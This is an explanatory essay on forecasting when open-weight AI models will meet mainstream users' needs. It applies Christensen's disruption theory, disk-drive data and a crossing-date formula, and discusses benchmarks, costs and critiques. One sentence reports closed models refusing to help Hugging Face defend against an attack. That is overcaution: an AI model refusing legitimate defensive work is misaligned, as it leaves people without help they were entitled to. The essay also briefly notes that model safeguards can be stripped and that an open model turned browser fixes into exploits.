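# Forecasting when open-weight AI models reach the performance mainstream users demand

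## What open-weight models are and what the forecast asks

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. Most of the well-known examples are large language models, which power chatbots and coding assistants. In 2026, most of the strongest open-weight models came from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The leading American systems, including Anthropic's Claude and most of OpenAI's GPT series, are closed, meaning people can use them only through products or paid interfaces run by the developer or its partners. Closed models have usually been more capable, and open-weight models have reached the same level some months later. The question to forecast is when open-weight models will be good enough for most of the people and firms that use AI. The answer depends on how fast the models improve and what their users need.

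AI developers once routinely published their models' parameters. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), an overview from a software analyst firm, traces the practice back to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model. OpenAI published the parameters of GPT-1 in 2018, held back those of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019 and kept GPT-3 closed in 2020. It released open-weight models again in 2025, with gpt-oss. Investors had noticed open-weight models by then. DeepSeek released a strong one at Christmas 2024, and 33 days later Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, temporarily lost over half a trillion dollars in market value.

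### Weights, and what publishing them allows

A language model calculates an output from input text, and a long list of numbers called weights determines what that output is. To train the model, the developer runs it on many examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs serve the developer's objective. According to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, the resulting file of weights for a model the size of Meta's Llama 4 holds hundreds of billions of values and can take up several hundred gigabytes.

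The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, describes three consequences of publishing that file. First, people can adapt the model, most often by fine-tuning it, which is further training on a smaller set of new examples, such as text in a language that the original data had little of. Second, they can run it on their own machines or rented ones, so a hospital doesn't have to send patient records to the developer. Third, the developer gives up control and cannot see who uses the model, moderate that use or withdraw access. Users may see this loss of control as a benefit, because the provider of a closed model can retire it at short notice and leave customers to rebuild whatever depended on it.

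An open-weight model is much easier to download than to run. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its file takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, lists 64 or more specialised chips in its configuration for serving the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Anyone without such equipment has to go through a hosting company and pay by the amount of text processed, much as with a closed model, but many companies can host the same open-weight model and compete on price. The researchers Nagle and Yue, whom MIT Sloan quotes, liken the resulting pressure to that of a commodity market. Smaller open-weight models run on modest hardware but perform worse. In Mozilla's chart, the best one that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top score, and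 the best one that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below it. Anyone making a forecast about "open models" therefore has to specify where the user means to run them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of release options, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models whose weights, data and code are free of restrictions. A model counts as closed unless outsiders can download its weights, even if customers can fine-tune it through the developer's interface, as with GPT-5.

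Open-weight models are not necessarily open-source, although many people use the terms interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires an open-source AI system to provide its parameters, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Few models qualify. OLMo, from the research institute AI2, comes with its data and code, but Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases and found none that supplied the required data information. Some open-weight licences also restrict commercial use. The missing data and code make little difference to someone who only wants good answers, but they matter more for the forecast. Outsiders who have only the weights can adapt a model but cannot reproduce the process that made it, so the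 supply of better open-weight models depends on developers choosing to keep publishing them.

### Benchmarks and capability indexes

Whether one model has caught up with another is usually judged with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as programming problems with tests that the code must pass. A single benchmark can no longer separate the best models once they all score close to 100%, so a capability index combines many benchmarks into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, draws on 41 of them. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that have taken several, and a model scores higher if it does well on the harder ones. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150, so a score of 140 has meaning only by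 comparison with other models. Other indexes use different scales. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which journalists often cite, also changes its tests from one version to the next, so its scores are comparable only within a version. Developers can also tune a model to do well on particular tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively, which would make open models look closer to closed ones than they are.

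### Two curves

With a scale of this kind, the forecast depends on two curves plotted against time. Performance offered is the score of the best open-weight model at each date. Performance demanded is the score that a stated group of users needs, or can make use of, at each date. The crossing date is when performance offered first equals performance demanded. To estimate it, a forecaster needs to know where both curves stand today and how fast each is rising. If open-weight models start below what users need, and needs rise as fast as the models improve, the curves never cross, however capable the models become.

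The curve for performance demanded is much harder to draw. In one afternoon, the same person might ask for a taco recipe and for a change to a company's software that would take a skilled programmer a full working day. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, doubts that a model must be able to settle Erdős conjectures, a family of hard mathematical problems, to supply the recipe. Performance demanded is low for this request, and there is little reason for it to rise, since tacos will be no harder to make next year.

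The software task demands far more of a model. On data up to September 2026, Mozilla estimated that closed models could complete tasks that take human experts 8 to 12 hours, with a 50% success rate, and that open-weight models reached that level about four months later. That rate may be enough for a programmer who can check the result in ten minutes, but one whose errors would reach paying customers may want 95%, so the same model would not yet be good enough for the same task. Users' demands are also likely to rise, because someone who has successfully handed over a day's work may next try a week's.

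A forecast must therefore specify the users, their tasks and what is being measured. One natural measure is coverage, the share of users' actual requests that a model answers acceptably. An AI investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* expected open models to eventually handle 95% of enterprise queries, with OpenAI or Anthropic perhaps taking the rest. That figure is a guess, and even if it proves right, the remaining 5% may include the work firms would pay most for.

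### Matching, sufficing and use

People who say that open models have "caught up" may mean that these models match the best closed model, that they are good enough for most users, or that most users have adopted them. These events can be years apart, and some may never happen.

Matching compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of what users need. Analysts express the distance either as a score gap, the difference in points on one date, or as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model reaching the same score. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison reported a small gap on the Artificial Analysis index, where Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 and the best closed model at the time scored 58. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* predicted that the lag would vanish on that date, but it did not. HeadTopics'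 *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of a comparison by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, gives the scores for that date on a different index: 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, a newer closed model. Because closed models also improve, a forecast of matching has to predict the next closed release as well as the next open one.

The crossing date marks when open-weight models suffice for users, which can be well before they match the best closed models. RedMonk sets its threshold at the level that new models from Anthropic and OpenAI reached in November 2025, which in its view made them massively more useful than anything earlier. By that standard, open-weight models became good enough in April 2026 or around August, depending on how one defines the term, while still trailing the closed frontier, the best performance publicly available from closed models. RedMonk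 chose the threshold by judgement, and a stricter one would give a later date. An open-weight model could also match the best closed model before it suffices, if no model can yet do the task the user needs.

Whether people use a model depends on price, habit, technical support and security rules as well as performance. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, a Mozilla report found that 73% of large enterprises had adopted closed AI and 57% had adopted open models. The report put the average difference in capability at only 3.3 percentage points. A model that performs well enough for mainstream users may still go unused for a long time, so low adoption is weak evidence that its performance is inadequate.

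### Who needs the date

Buyers need the forecast because the savings from open-weight models can be large. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. The closed model Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In an older pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. But a firm that runs its own model has to manage the hardware, security and updates, and needs engineers who can do so, as Business Standard notes. That investment takes time to pay off, so the firm has to judge whether an open-weight model is good enough now and will still be good enough once its needs have grown. A firm can lose money by switching too early, or by signing a long contract for a closed model shortly before open-weight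 models reach the performance mainstream users demand.

The revenue of closed-model developers depends on how much better their models are than those anyone can download. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing stock-market listings in 2026 at valuations that, in Axios's view, depend on frontier AI staying scarce. In a column carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026), Gautam Mukunda cites OpenAI's projection of $14 billion in losses for 2026 and notes that a rival selling last year's level of performance pays nothing to advance the frontier. The crossing date may also affect the curves. In his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert argues that strong open-weight models cut closed developers' margins, which leaves them less to invest in their next models and makes it harder for them to raise money. He expects this to slow progress at the frontier somewhat, but not to displace the leading companies.

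Governments have to plan for what will be widely available, and a published model stays available. Websites can take down the file, as Bengio and colleagues explain, but they cannot delete the copies people have already made, and users can strip out the safeguards. AISI therefore treats the lag in hacking ability, which it measured at four to seven months, as time for defenders to strengthen their systems before similar abilities circulate without safeguards. In an October 2026 experiment listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Open weights also help defenders. When Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, was attacked in 2026, closed models refused to help with the defence, so the company used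 a GLM model instead, RedMonk reports. The threshold that matters to a government may therefore be the level at which a capability becomes dangerous, which can be far above or below what most users need.

### Three rival answers

One answer is that open-weight models have already reached the performance mainstream users demand for much of what people do with AI. Raffel suggests that small open-weight models may already be good enough for some tasks, and that further improvements in frontier models mainly save their users effort.

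Another way to forecast this is to measure how long open-weight models take to match the best closed models and project that lag forward, assuming that they will eventually reach any level closed models reach. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months in the first part of 2026.

The remaining answer is that users' needs rise along with the best models, so open-weight models catch up only with what users wanted some time ago. Mukunda's column mostly argues the opposite, that cheap models will satisfy most of the market. But Mukunda also reports giving Claude tasks that would have been unthinkable a year earlier, and processing ten times as much text to do them.

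## Comparing performance offered with performance demanded

The method of plotting what a technology offers against what its users need comes from research into why leading companies lose their markets. *The Innovator's Dilemma* (Christensen, 1997) examined makers of hard disk drives, using the specifications of every model introduced worldwide between 1975 and 1994. Dominant companies repeatedly lost the industry to makers of smaller drives, which at first stored far less data. Christensen called the smaller drives disruptive technologies. Such a technology starts out worse than the established one by the main market's standards and sells to other customers, who value something else about it. It then improves until the main market can use it too.

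### The trajectory map

To draw what Christensen calls a trajectory map, an analyst picks the attribute that the main market values most, which for disk drives was capacity in megabytes (MB). The analyst then plots how much capacity each type of drive offered each year. Christensen used the average of all new models of a given physical size. Separate lines show how much capacity each group of buyers demanded, which Christensen took to be the amount that came with the median-priced computer of each class. The analyst then extends the lines to forecast when the line for a type of drive will meet the line for a group of buyers. At that point, the drive has enough capacity for a typical buyer in that group.

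In 1974 a typical mainframe, a big organisation's central computer, came with about 130 MB of disk capacity, and that figure grew by 15% a year for the next 15 years. The capacity of the 14-inch drives that mainframes used grew by 22% a year, so the drives gradually exceeded what the typical mainframe needed and found buyers among users of scientific computers and supercomputers. Researchers call this overshoot, meaning performance beyond what a group of users can use or will pay for.

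The first 8-inch drives, which appeared between 1978 and 1980, held 10 to 40 MB. Mainframe makers wanted 300 to 400 MB and had no interest in them. The new drives went into minicomputers, desk-side machines for which a 14-inch drive was too big and too expensive. The same thing happened in 1980 with 5.25-inch drives. They held 5 or 10 MB, but minicomputer makers wanted 40 to 60 MB, so the drives' makers sold them for desktop personal computers. Each type of drive then improved faster than its first customers' demands grew.

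| Drive | Growth in capacity offered, per year | Early main market | Growth in capacity demanded there, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-inch | 22% | Mainframes | 15% |
| 8-inch | over 40% | Minicomputers | 25% |
| 5.25-inch | about 50% | Desktop computers | 25% |

The performance of 8-inch drives also grew much faster than the performance mainframe users demanded, so by the mid-1980s the drives could serve the cheaper mainframes. Within three or four years they were replacing 14-inch drives in those machines, and Christensen reports that every maker of 14-inch drives eventually left the industry.

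### Calculating the crossing date

Some evidence supports assuming exponential growth, meaning growth by a steady percentage each year. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) reports that technical performance usually grows exponentially, at 3% to 65% a year depending on the field. It reports no similar pattern in what users need, so the assumption is better supported for performance offered than for performance demanded.

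Let p₀ be the performance offered today and g its growth rate, and let d₀ be the performance demanded today and h its growth rate. After t years the technology offers p₀·e^(gt) and users demand d₀·e^(ht). The crossing comes when the two are equal, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

t = ln(d₀/p₀) / (g − h)

The numerator measures how far short the technology falls today, and the denominator measures how fast that gap is closing. The rates are continuous, so annual growth of 40% enters as ln(1.40), or 0.336.

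Christensen's figures provide a worked example. In 1981 a typical 8-inch drive held 60 MB. The typical mainframe had 130 MB in 1974 and, growing by 15% a year, had reached about 346 MB by 1981. If the drives improved by 40% a year, t is ln(346/60) divided by (0.336 − 0.140), or 8.9 years, which puts the crossing in about 1990. 8-inch drives began to displace larger ones in mainframes several years before that, but this is compatible with the calculation because the displacement began with the cheaper mainframes and the calculation is for the median one. On these assumptions, a typical 8-inch drive would have held about 230 MB by 1985, against about 600 MB in the median mainframe, and some buyers evidently needed no more than that 230 MB. Christensen gives the drives' growth rate only as more than 40%, and a rate of 50% would bring the crossing forward by over two years.

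The 3.5-inch drive makes a better test, because Christensen gives both a starting point and a date for the crossing. In early 1985 engineers at Seagate, a leading maker of 5.25-inch drives, showed customers a working 3.5-inch prototype that held 20 MB. The customers, who built desktop computers, wanted 40 and 60 MB for their next machines, and Seagate cancelled the project. Suppose Seagate had assumed that the new drives would improve by 50% a year, like the 5.25-inch ones, and that desktop demand would keep growing by 25%. The formula then gives a crossing after 3.8 years, around the end of 1988, for a customer who needed 40 MB, and after six years, in early 1991, for one who needed 60 MB. Christensen dates the actual crossing to 1988. Seagate began shipping 3.5-inch drives that year, after the industry had already sold nearly $750 million worth of them.

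This is a respectable result for such a simple formula, but it makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The growth rates are averages over a period that runs to 1990, so nobody could have known them in 1985. The date also moves by more than two years depending on whether we use 40 or 60 MB, and both figures came from the same customer meetings.

Such errors grow as the growth rates of supply and demand approach each other. The table below shows the effect of misjudging the growth rate of supply by 0.05 in either direction, for a technology that offers a quarter of what users need while demand grows at a continuous rate of 0.20.

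| Growth of performance offered (g) | Years to crossing | If g is really 0.05 lower | If g is really 0.05 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.40 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 5.5 |
| 0.30 | 13.9 | 27.7 | 9.2 |
| 0.25 | 27.7 | never | 13.9 |
| 0.20 | never | never | 27.7 |

The error hardly matters in the top row, but in the fourth row the true answer could be 14 years or never, so a published forecast of "28 years" would give readers very little information. For small errors, the date shifts by roughly t/(g − h) times the error in either growth rate, so the shift is largest when the crossing is distant and the rates are close. A mistake about today's shortfall also shifts the date more when the rates are close. If users need twice as much as the forecaster thinks, the crossing comes later by ln(2)/(g − h), which is 2.3 years in the top row and almost 14 in the fourth.

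A technology that starts below what users need will not reach it unless g is larger than h. If g equals h, the technology stays the same proportion below. If g is smaller than h, it falls further behind, and the formula returns a negative number, which corresponds to the past date when the two lines would have met if the same trends had held.

The ratio d₀/p₀ is meaningful for megabytes, where zero means no storage, but not for scales with an arbitrary zero, such as the capability indexes for AI models. If scores on such a scale rise in a straight line, the forecaster can instead divide the shortfall in points by the difference between the yearly point gains of supply and demand. The warnings about similar growth rates also apply to this method.

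### What users need and what they will pay for

The demand line represents many users with different needs. *Demand Heterogeneity and Technology Evolution* (Adner and Levinthal, 2001) describes each user with two numbers. The functional threshold is the lowest performance the user will consider at any price. A machinist who drills high-precision parts, for example, has no use for an imprecise drill press, even a nearly free one. The net-utility threshold is the highest price the user will pay for a product that only just meets the functional threshold. Two firms with the same functional threshold can have very different net-utility thresholds, for instance because one will use the product to serve far more customers, or because the other already owns a passable substitute.

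Customers who will pay a lot for a technology do not always require high performance from it. The first buyers of Xerox copiers were firms that made master plates for offset printing. They could use a crude, unreliable machine profitably, while ordinary offices needed a far more dependable one and had to wait years for it to be developed. Sales of a new technology can therefore fund its improvement long before it reaches the performance the main market requires.

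Users set no upper limit on performance, since hardly anyone refuses a product for being too good. Adner and Levinthal assume that each further improvement is worth less to them than the one before. Suppose a buyer would reject a product below the functional threshold at any price, but would pay $100 for one that just meets it, $20 more for one twice as good, another $10 for a further doubling and $5 for the next. A product with eight times the required performance is then worth $135 to this buyer, and one with twice the required performance is worth $120. The buyer will choose the weaker product if it is more than $15 cheaper, even though it has only a quarter of the performance.

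This is why price becomes decisive once a product is good enough, and the price that matters is that of the whole product. By Christensen's figures, storage in 1981 cost $200 per megabyte on a 5.25-inch drive and $50 per megabyte on an 8-inch drive. But the smaller drive cost $2,000 and the larger one $3,000, so a buyer who needed no more than 10 MB would save $1,000 by choosing the smaller drive.

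Ron Adner took the argument further in *When Are Technologies Disruptive?* (2002) by examining the demand conditions that let an inferior technology displace a better one. Much depends on how far the preferences of different market segments overlap, meaning how much an improvement made for one segment is also worth to another. With little overlap, the technologies develop in isolation and hardly compete. If the overlap is about equal in both directions, each technology becomes a threat in the other's market. Disruption comes from lopsided overlap, as with disk drives. When 8-inch drives gained capacity for minicomputer users, they also became more useful to mainframe users, but 14-inch drives remained too large for minicomputers even as their capacity grew. Makers of 8-inch drives could therefore enter the mainframe market, while makers of 14-inch drives could not enter the minicomputer market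 without building a different product.

Because of differences like these, a forecast has to specify its users. The thresholds also show that the demand line is ambiguous. It could mark the minimum that users will accept or the level beyond which they stop paying for more, and these may differ widely. Christensen's line instead records what people bought, which depends on what they could afford. The price of a megabyte fell by about 5% a quarter for more than 20 years, so a buyer who spent the same sum on storage every year would have received about 23% more capacity each time. Demand in the minicomputer and desktop markets, as Christensen measured it, grew by 25% a year. Rising need may explain part of that growth, but a line based on purchases would have climbed steeply even if nobody's needs had changed, because storage was getting cheaper.

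Adner and Levinthal take the opposite extreme, and their simulation assumes that users' preferences never change. The formula's growth rate for demand is then zero, and any technology that keeps improving must eventually satisfy everyone. They call users who have reached this point "technologically satisfied" and expect firms to keep improving the product anyway, since buyers will still choose the better of two products at the same price. Personal computers seem to have followed this pattern for a while. Computing power more than quadrupled between 1992 and 1996, while the average machine still cost about $2,000. Stable prices are only indirect evidence of satisfied users, however, because competition could have kept the price at $2,000 even if buyers needed all the additional power.

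### The method's record

A trajectory map is easy to draw in hindsight, when it is clear which attribute mattered and the figures for both lines are available. Danneels (2004), in *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered*, notes that a forecaster has neither advantage. A young technology has little history to extrapolate, and the market it will eventually serve may not exist yet. Many products also have too many relevant attributes for a single chart. Car buyers, for example, weigh range, acceleration, safety, running costs and styling, among other things, and a car that is good enough on one may fall far short on another.

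Danneels also criticizes Christensen for choosing only successful disruptive technologies as case studies, which leaves out failures such as the Iridium satellite phone system. Successes alone cannot show how often a forecast of success would have been wrong, although Danneels acknowledges that Christensen never claimed every candidate succeeds. A fair test would follow every technology that grew out of some scientific field, such as genetics, probably for decades.

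Some forecasts made in advance have failed. Christensen and a co-author, Joseph Bower, expected 1.8-inch drives to repeat the pattern of the larger sizes and warned companies that were keeping to the 2.5-inch format. When a marketing executive at the drive maker Conner Peripherals disagreed in public, they replied that he was making exactly the mistake they had described. *DTACK REVISITED*, a 1995 commentary, also questioned the expected boom in 1.8-inch drives, as well as the assumption that storage capacity was growing by only 50% a year. Early signs favoured Christensen and Bower. By 1995 newcomers held 98% of a $130 million market for 1.8-inch drives, whose largest initial use was in portable heart monitors. But the larger formats came to dominate the industry, and production of 1.8-inch drives ended.

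*How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, by King and Baatartogtokh in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives that account of the dispute. It also describes a second failure, from 2003, when Christensen and Michael Raynor predicted that ultrasound would displace medical imaging based on radiation. X-ray tomography and then magnetic resonance imaging improved so much that ultrasound stayed limited to special uses such as prenatal care. A forecaster who projected ultrasound's improvement forward and held doctors' requirements fixed would have missed this outcome, because the established methods were improving too and hospitals could ask for more.

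King and Baatartogtokh reviewed the theory's own examples, all 77 cases that Christensen and Raynor discuss in two books. They questioned at least one expert on each case, without mentioning disruption until the end of the interview. In only seven cases (9%) did the experts find all four elements that King and Baatartogtokh regard as central to the theory. In 24 cases the experts saw no meaningful prior trajectory of improvement by the established companies, in 30 they doubted that those companies could respond, and in 29 they found that the companies had not floundered as a result of disruption.

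Overshoot was the weakest element. In 60 of the 77 cases (78%), the experts thought that established companies were neither exceeding their customers' needs nor likely to. One physician, asked whether surgery had overshot patients' needs before less invasive methods arrived, wondered whether that would mean "too little risk of death". The reviewers had expected computing to be an exception, but it was not. Data rates on local computer networks rose quickly, for example, and customers kept finding uses for them.

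This finding matters for forecasts because, if the best available product doesn't exceed what users need, the demand line lies at or above that product's line. A cheaper rival then has to at least match the leader to be good enough, so there is no period when it meets users' needs while still trailing the leader. The formula still works in such a market, but h will be close to the growth rate of the best product, so a rival has to improve faster than the leader to cross the demand line at all.

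The review relies on the judgement of only one or a few experts per case, and it represents customers' needs as a single line, although it acknowledges that needs vary. An expert who says that an industry had not overshot its customers may be thinking of typical customers and overlooking a satisfied minority at the low end of the market, where disruption is supposed to begin. However, correcting a few misjudged cases would not raise the 9% figure to a majority.

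Christensen had already answered earlier critics by arguing that statistical studies use measures too blunt to detect disruption, and that careful analysis of individual cases supports the theory. This reply has some force against studies that count which firms entered or left an industry. Danneels describes two that found experienced disk-drive makers more likely to enter new market niches and less likely to go out of business. These findings seem to contradict Christensen, but his claim was that such firms lost their position as market leaders, which neither study examined. The reply is much weaker against King and Baatartogtokh, who examined individual cases that Christensen himself had chosen. They would keep the theory as a warning to managers and apply it in full only where performance is rising faster than customers can absorb it. A forecaster therefore has to establish whether that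 condition holds, meaning whether g exceeds h.

In *Demystifying Disruption*, Sood and Tellis studied 36 technologies from seven markets. Technologies that at first performed worse than the existing one came from established companies as often as from newcomers. They were no cheaper than the older technologies, and they rarely disrupted firms. A technology that fell behind a rival in performance could also regain the lead, and many rivals coexisted.

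A method that extends two smooth lines has trouble with repeated crossings, because such lines meet only once. Technologies often advance in a series of S-shaped curves, each flattening out until a new approach takes over. In Christensen's data, drives that used the older materials for disks and recording heads went from 1 to 20 megabits per square inch between 1976 and 1989, and progress then began to level off. New thin-film materials restored the old rate of growth, after pioneers had each spent more than eight years and $50 million on the disks alone. Extending an exponential line assumes that the next approach will arrive in time to sustain the growth. Sood and Tellis counted crossings between one technology and another. A crossing between a technology's performance and users' needs may last longer, because a product that is good enough stays good enough until the needs change, though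 the crossing can still reverse if needs rise sharply.

More encouragingly for forecasters, Sood and Tellis also built a model to predict disruption, and it performed well on data they had not used to fit it. Danneels had asked for this kind of evidence.

### How established companies respond

Companies decide when to enter a market and whether to adopt a rival's technology, and these decisions affect how fast technologies improve and how the market is divided. The trajectory map leaves these decisions out and takes its lines as given. *Disruptive Timing* models them as a game between two firms. A newcomer chooses when to launch a new technology, and the established firm (the incumbent) chooses whether and when to switch to it. Each technology improves partly through general progress, which benefits any firm using the technology, and partly through experience, which only the firm selling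 it accumulates. An incumbent that switches pays a fixed cost and gives up its accumulated experience with the old technology.

The incumbent's best response depends on how much faster general progress is for the new technology than for the old one. If this advantage is smaller than the rate at which the incumbent learns from selling the old product, waiting makes switching less attractive, so the incumbent should switch immediately or never. If the advantage is larger, it can make sense for the incumbent to lose customers to the newcomer for a while and switch once the new technology has matured.

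In what the paper calls perfect disruption, the incumbent never switches and the newcomer's market share grows towards 100%. In passing disruption, the newcomer enters immediately, and the incumbent switches after a delay, wins back some customers and then shares the market. The incumbent may also switch at once, which splits the market from the start. If the new technology improves too slowly, the newcomer can attract customers at first but later lose them all.

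A technology that improves moderately fast can, counterintuitively, endanger an incumbent more than one that improves very fast. Rapid improvement eventually makes the case for switching obvious. If the new technology instead remains inferior for a decade, the incumbent spends those years gaining experience with the old product and accumulating reasons to stay with it.

The model also shows why a crossing need not produce a sudden change in sales. The paper uses a number, β, to represent how much customers' tastes differ. If the newcomer's product has strength E and the incumbent's has strength I, the newcomer's market share is 1/(1 + e^((I − E)/β)). Products of equal strength get half the market each. A newcomer that trails by β still gets about 27%, and one that leads by β gets about 73%. The more customers' tastes differ, the longer the transition takes. The model compares the two products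 only with each other, not with users' needs, so it addresses which product customers will choose but not when the newcomer's becomes good enough for them.

Seagate's later history resembles a delayed switch. The company entered the 3.5-inch market late and lost ground, but it survived, and by 1994 it had sales of $3.5 billion, compared with a combined $4.5 billion for Conner and Quantum, according to *DTACK REVISITED*. An observer in 1987 might reasonably have expected it to fail. *Disruptive Timing* argues that perfect and passing disruption look alike while they are happening, and that it can take years or decades to tell which one occurred. It applies this point to Google's slow response to ChatGPT.

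## The view that open models are already good enough for most uses

Some people believe that open-weight models already perform well enough for most of what people do with AI. They generally expect closed models to stay ahead, but doubt that most users have much use for the extra performance.

### Why users might stop needing better models

Raffel compares language models to airliners, an example taken from a talk by Maciej Cegłowski. When Boeing developed the 747 in the mid-1960s, aircraft had been getting faster for years, and the company's main project was a supersonic airliner. Some sixty years later, airliners still resemble the 747, and supersonic travel never became widespread because halving the time of an Atlantic crossing was not worth the cost, inconvenience and noise. Raffel wonders whether AI will follow the same course. Raffel cites an Epoch AI estimate that training costs for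 new models rise about fivefold a year, and at some point the next improvement may not justify the cost.

Passengers would presumably have taken the faster plane at the same fare, so price was limiting demand. The comparison therefore works only if capable models stay expensive, and Raffel also cites evidence that they don't. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so it falls to an eighth in two years. Falling costs help the makers of small models, whose work Raffel would like to see more of, but they also let users who had been content with weaker models afford last year's best ones.

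Gautam Mukunda's column in Advisor Perspectives addresses the objection that more intelligence, unlike more disk capacity, may always be useful. "Christensen's theory doesn't require a universal ceiling," Mukunda replies. Models only have to improve faster than the needs of customers who make up most of the market. Even if the most demanding users keep wanting more, the companies that serve them will lose everyone else to cheaper products. Mukunda makes an exception for artificial general intelligence, because it would be a sudden leap and the theory describes steady improvement.

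The column's evidence that models have overshot their users' needs is weak. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, about 800,000 people a day, or 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, were still choosing it over the more capable GPT-5. They liked GPT-4o for its warmth, so they may have wanted a warmer model rather than a less capable one. Mukunda's other figures concern supply. The gap between open and closed models on one standard benchmark shrank from 8% to 1.7% in a year, and DeepSeek charged about 90% less than OpenAI. These figures show that rivals were close and cheap, but not that customers had more capability than they needed. King and Baatartogtokh found that such overshoot was missing from most of the theory's own examples.

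The argument is more convincing when made one task at a time, as Pateder does in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*. Pateder often asks Claude about cooking, fitness and cars, and did not find Anthropic's Fable 5 much better at such questions than earlier Claude models. A smarter model probably won't plan a better dinner, just as an employee who is smarter than the job requires doesn't do it noticeably better. Returns diminish at different points for different tasks. Pateder noticed no improvement in ordering burrito bowls, but calls Fable 5 a game changer for difficult software engineering.

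On a trajectory map, each of these tasks would have its own flat demand line, and improving open models would cross the easiest ones first. Whether open models are already good enough for most uses therefore depends on how many requests are easy. Some evidence suggests that many are. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) found that the best model able to run on a personal machine answered 71.3% of a sample of one-off requests in 2025, up from 23.2% in 2023. All of this applies only to tasks people already give to AI, not to those they may take up once models can do them.

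As an example of a needlessly strong model, Raffel cites Simon Willison, who asked Fable to fix a small fault in a user interface. Fable built a custom framework for running the app and taking screenshots, then changed two lines of code. Raffel guesses that a weaker model would have done the job better if someone had given it suitable tools. That may be true for a professional programmer who can supply the tools, but someone who can't may need a stronger model that can build its own to get the fault fixed at all.

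### The claim of parity

Grogan (2026) goes further in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, arguing that by March 2026 open models had already reached "performance parity with commercial offerings for most tasks". In this account, open developers caught up because closed ones were paying increasingly more for smaller gains. GPT-3 beat GPT-2 by 20 to 60 percentage points on various language tasks, while GPT-4 beat GPT-3 by only 15 to 20 points on major tests, at well over ten times the training cost. Meta's open-weight Llama 3 then matched GPT-4 for most practical applications, and DeepSeek-R1 matched the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of under $6 million.

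The gains are shrinking partly because test scores cannot exceed 100%. GPT-4 raised the score on MMLU, a broad exam, from about 70% to 86.4%. It could have added at most about 30 points, and it eliminated more than half of the remaining errors. The examples of catching up also compare open models with closed ones that were no longer new. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) notes that DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI announced o1, so this example shows how quickly an open developer could follow a closed one.

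*Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that by the end of April 2026 the best open-weight models scored 54 on the company's index and the best closed model, GPT-5.5, scored 60. The six-point gap may make no difference to most tasks because, as Pateder argues, they don't need the extra capability. The benchmark results and training costs that Grogan relies on cannot show how many tasks don't need it.

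Grogan's better argument is that capability increasingly depends on the whole system. A smaller model can outperform a larger one on reasoning problems if it has more time, and search and other tools make up for missing information. A model's score on its own may therefore understate what it can do for a user. However, closed models can use the same methods, so these techniques help open models reach a fixed threshold more than they help them catch up with the leading model.

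### Models that run on a user's own machine

Some people set a stricter test and ask when a good enough model will run on a computer the user already owns. Such a model costs nothing per request and works offline. The main constraint is memory, because the machine has to hold the model's weights.

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how far open models that fit on a single high-end gaming graphics card trailed the frontier. It used Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 and has 32 GB of memory. Quantization, which compresses a model by storing its parameters less precisely, can shrink each one to about 0.54 bytes. Keeping track of 8,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) takes about 6.6 GB, and overhead takes another 2 GB or so. That leaves room for roughly 40 billion parameters. The older RTX 4090, with 24 GB, has room for about 27 billion.

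Epoch AI then identified the best open models within these limits and fitted one line to their scores over time and another to the best scores of any model. The open models' line trailed by an average of 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index and just over 7 months on each of two exams, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. The lag was longest, at 12.4 months, on LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. LM Arena has its own flaws, but it is the only one of the four measures that records users' preferences. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks.

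The memory estimate works best for short exchanges. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps, and Epoch AI notes that these can average 20,000 tokens, which would take up 15 GB. By the same arithmetic, the RTX 5090 would have room for only about 25 billion parameters.

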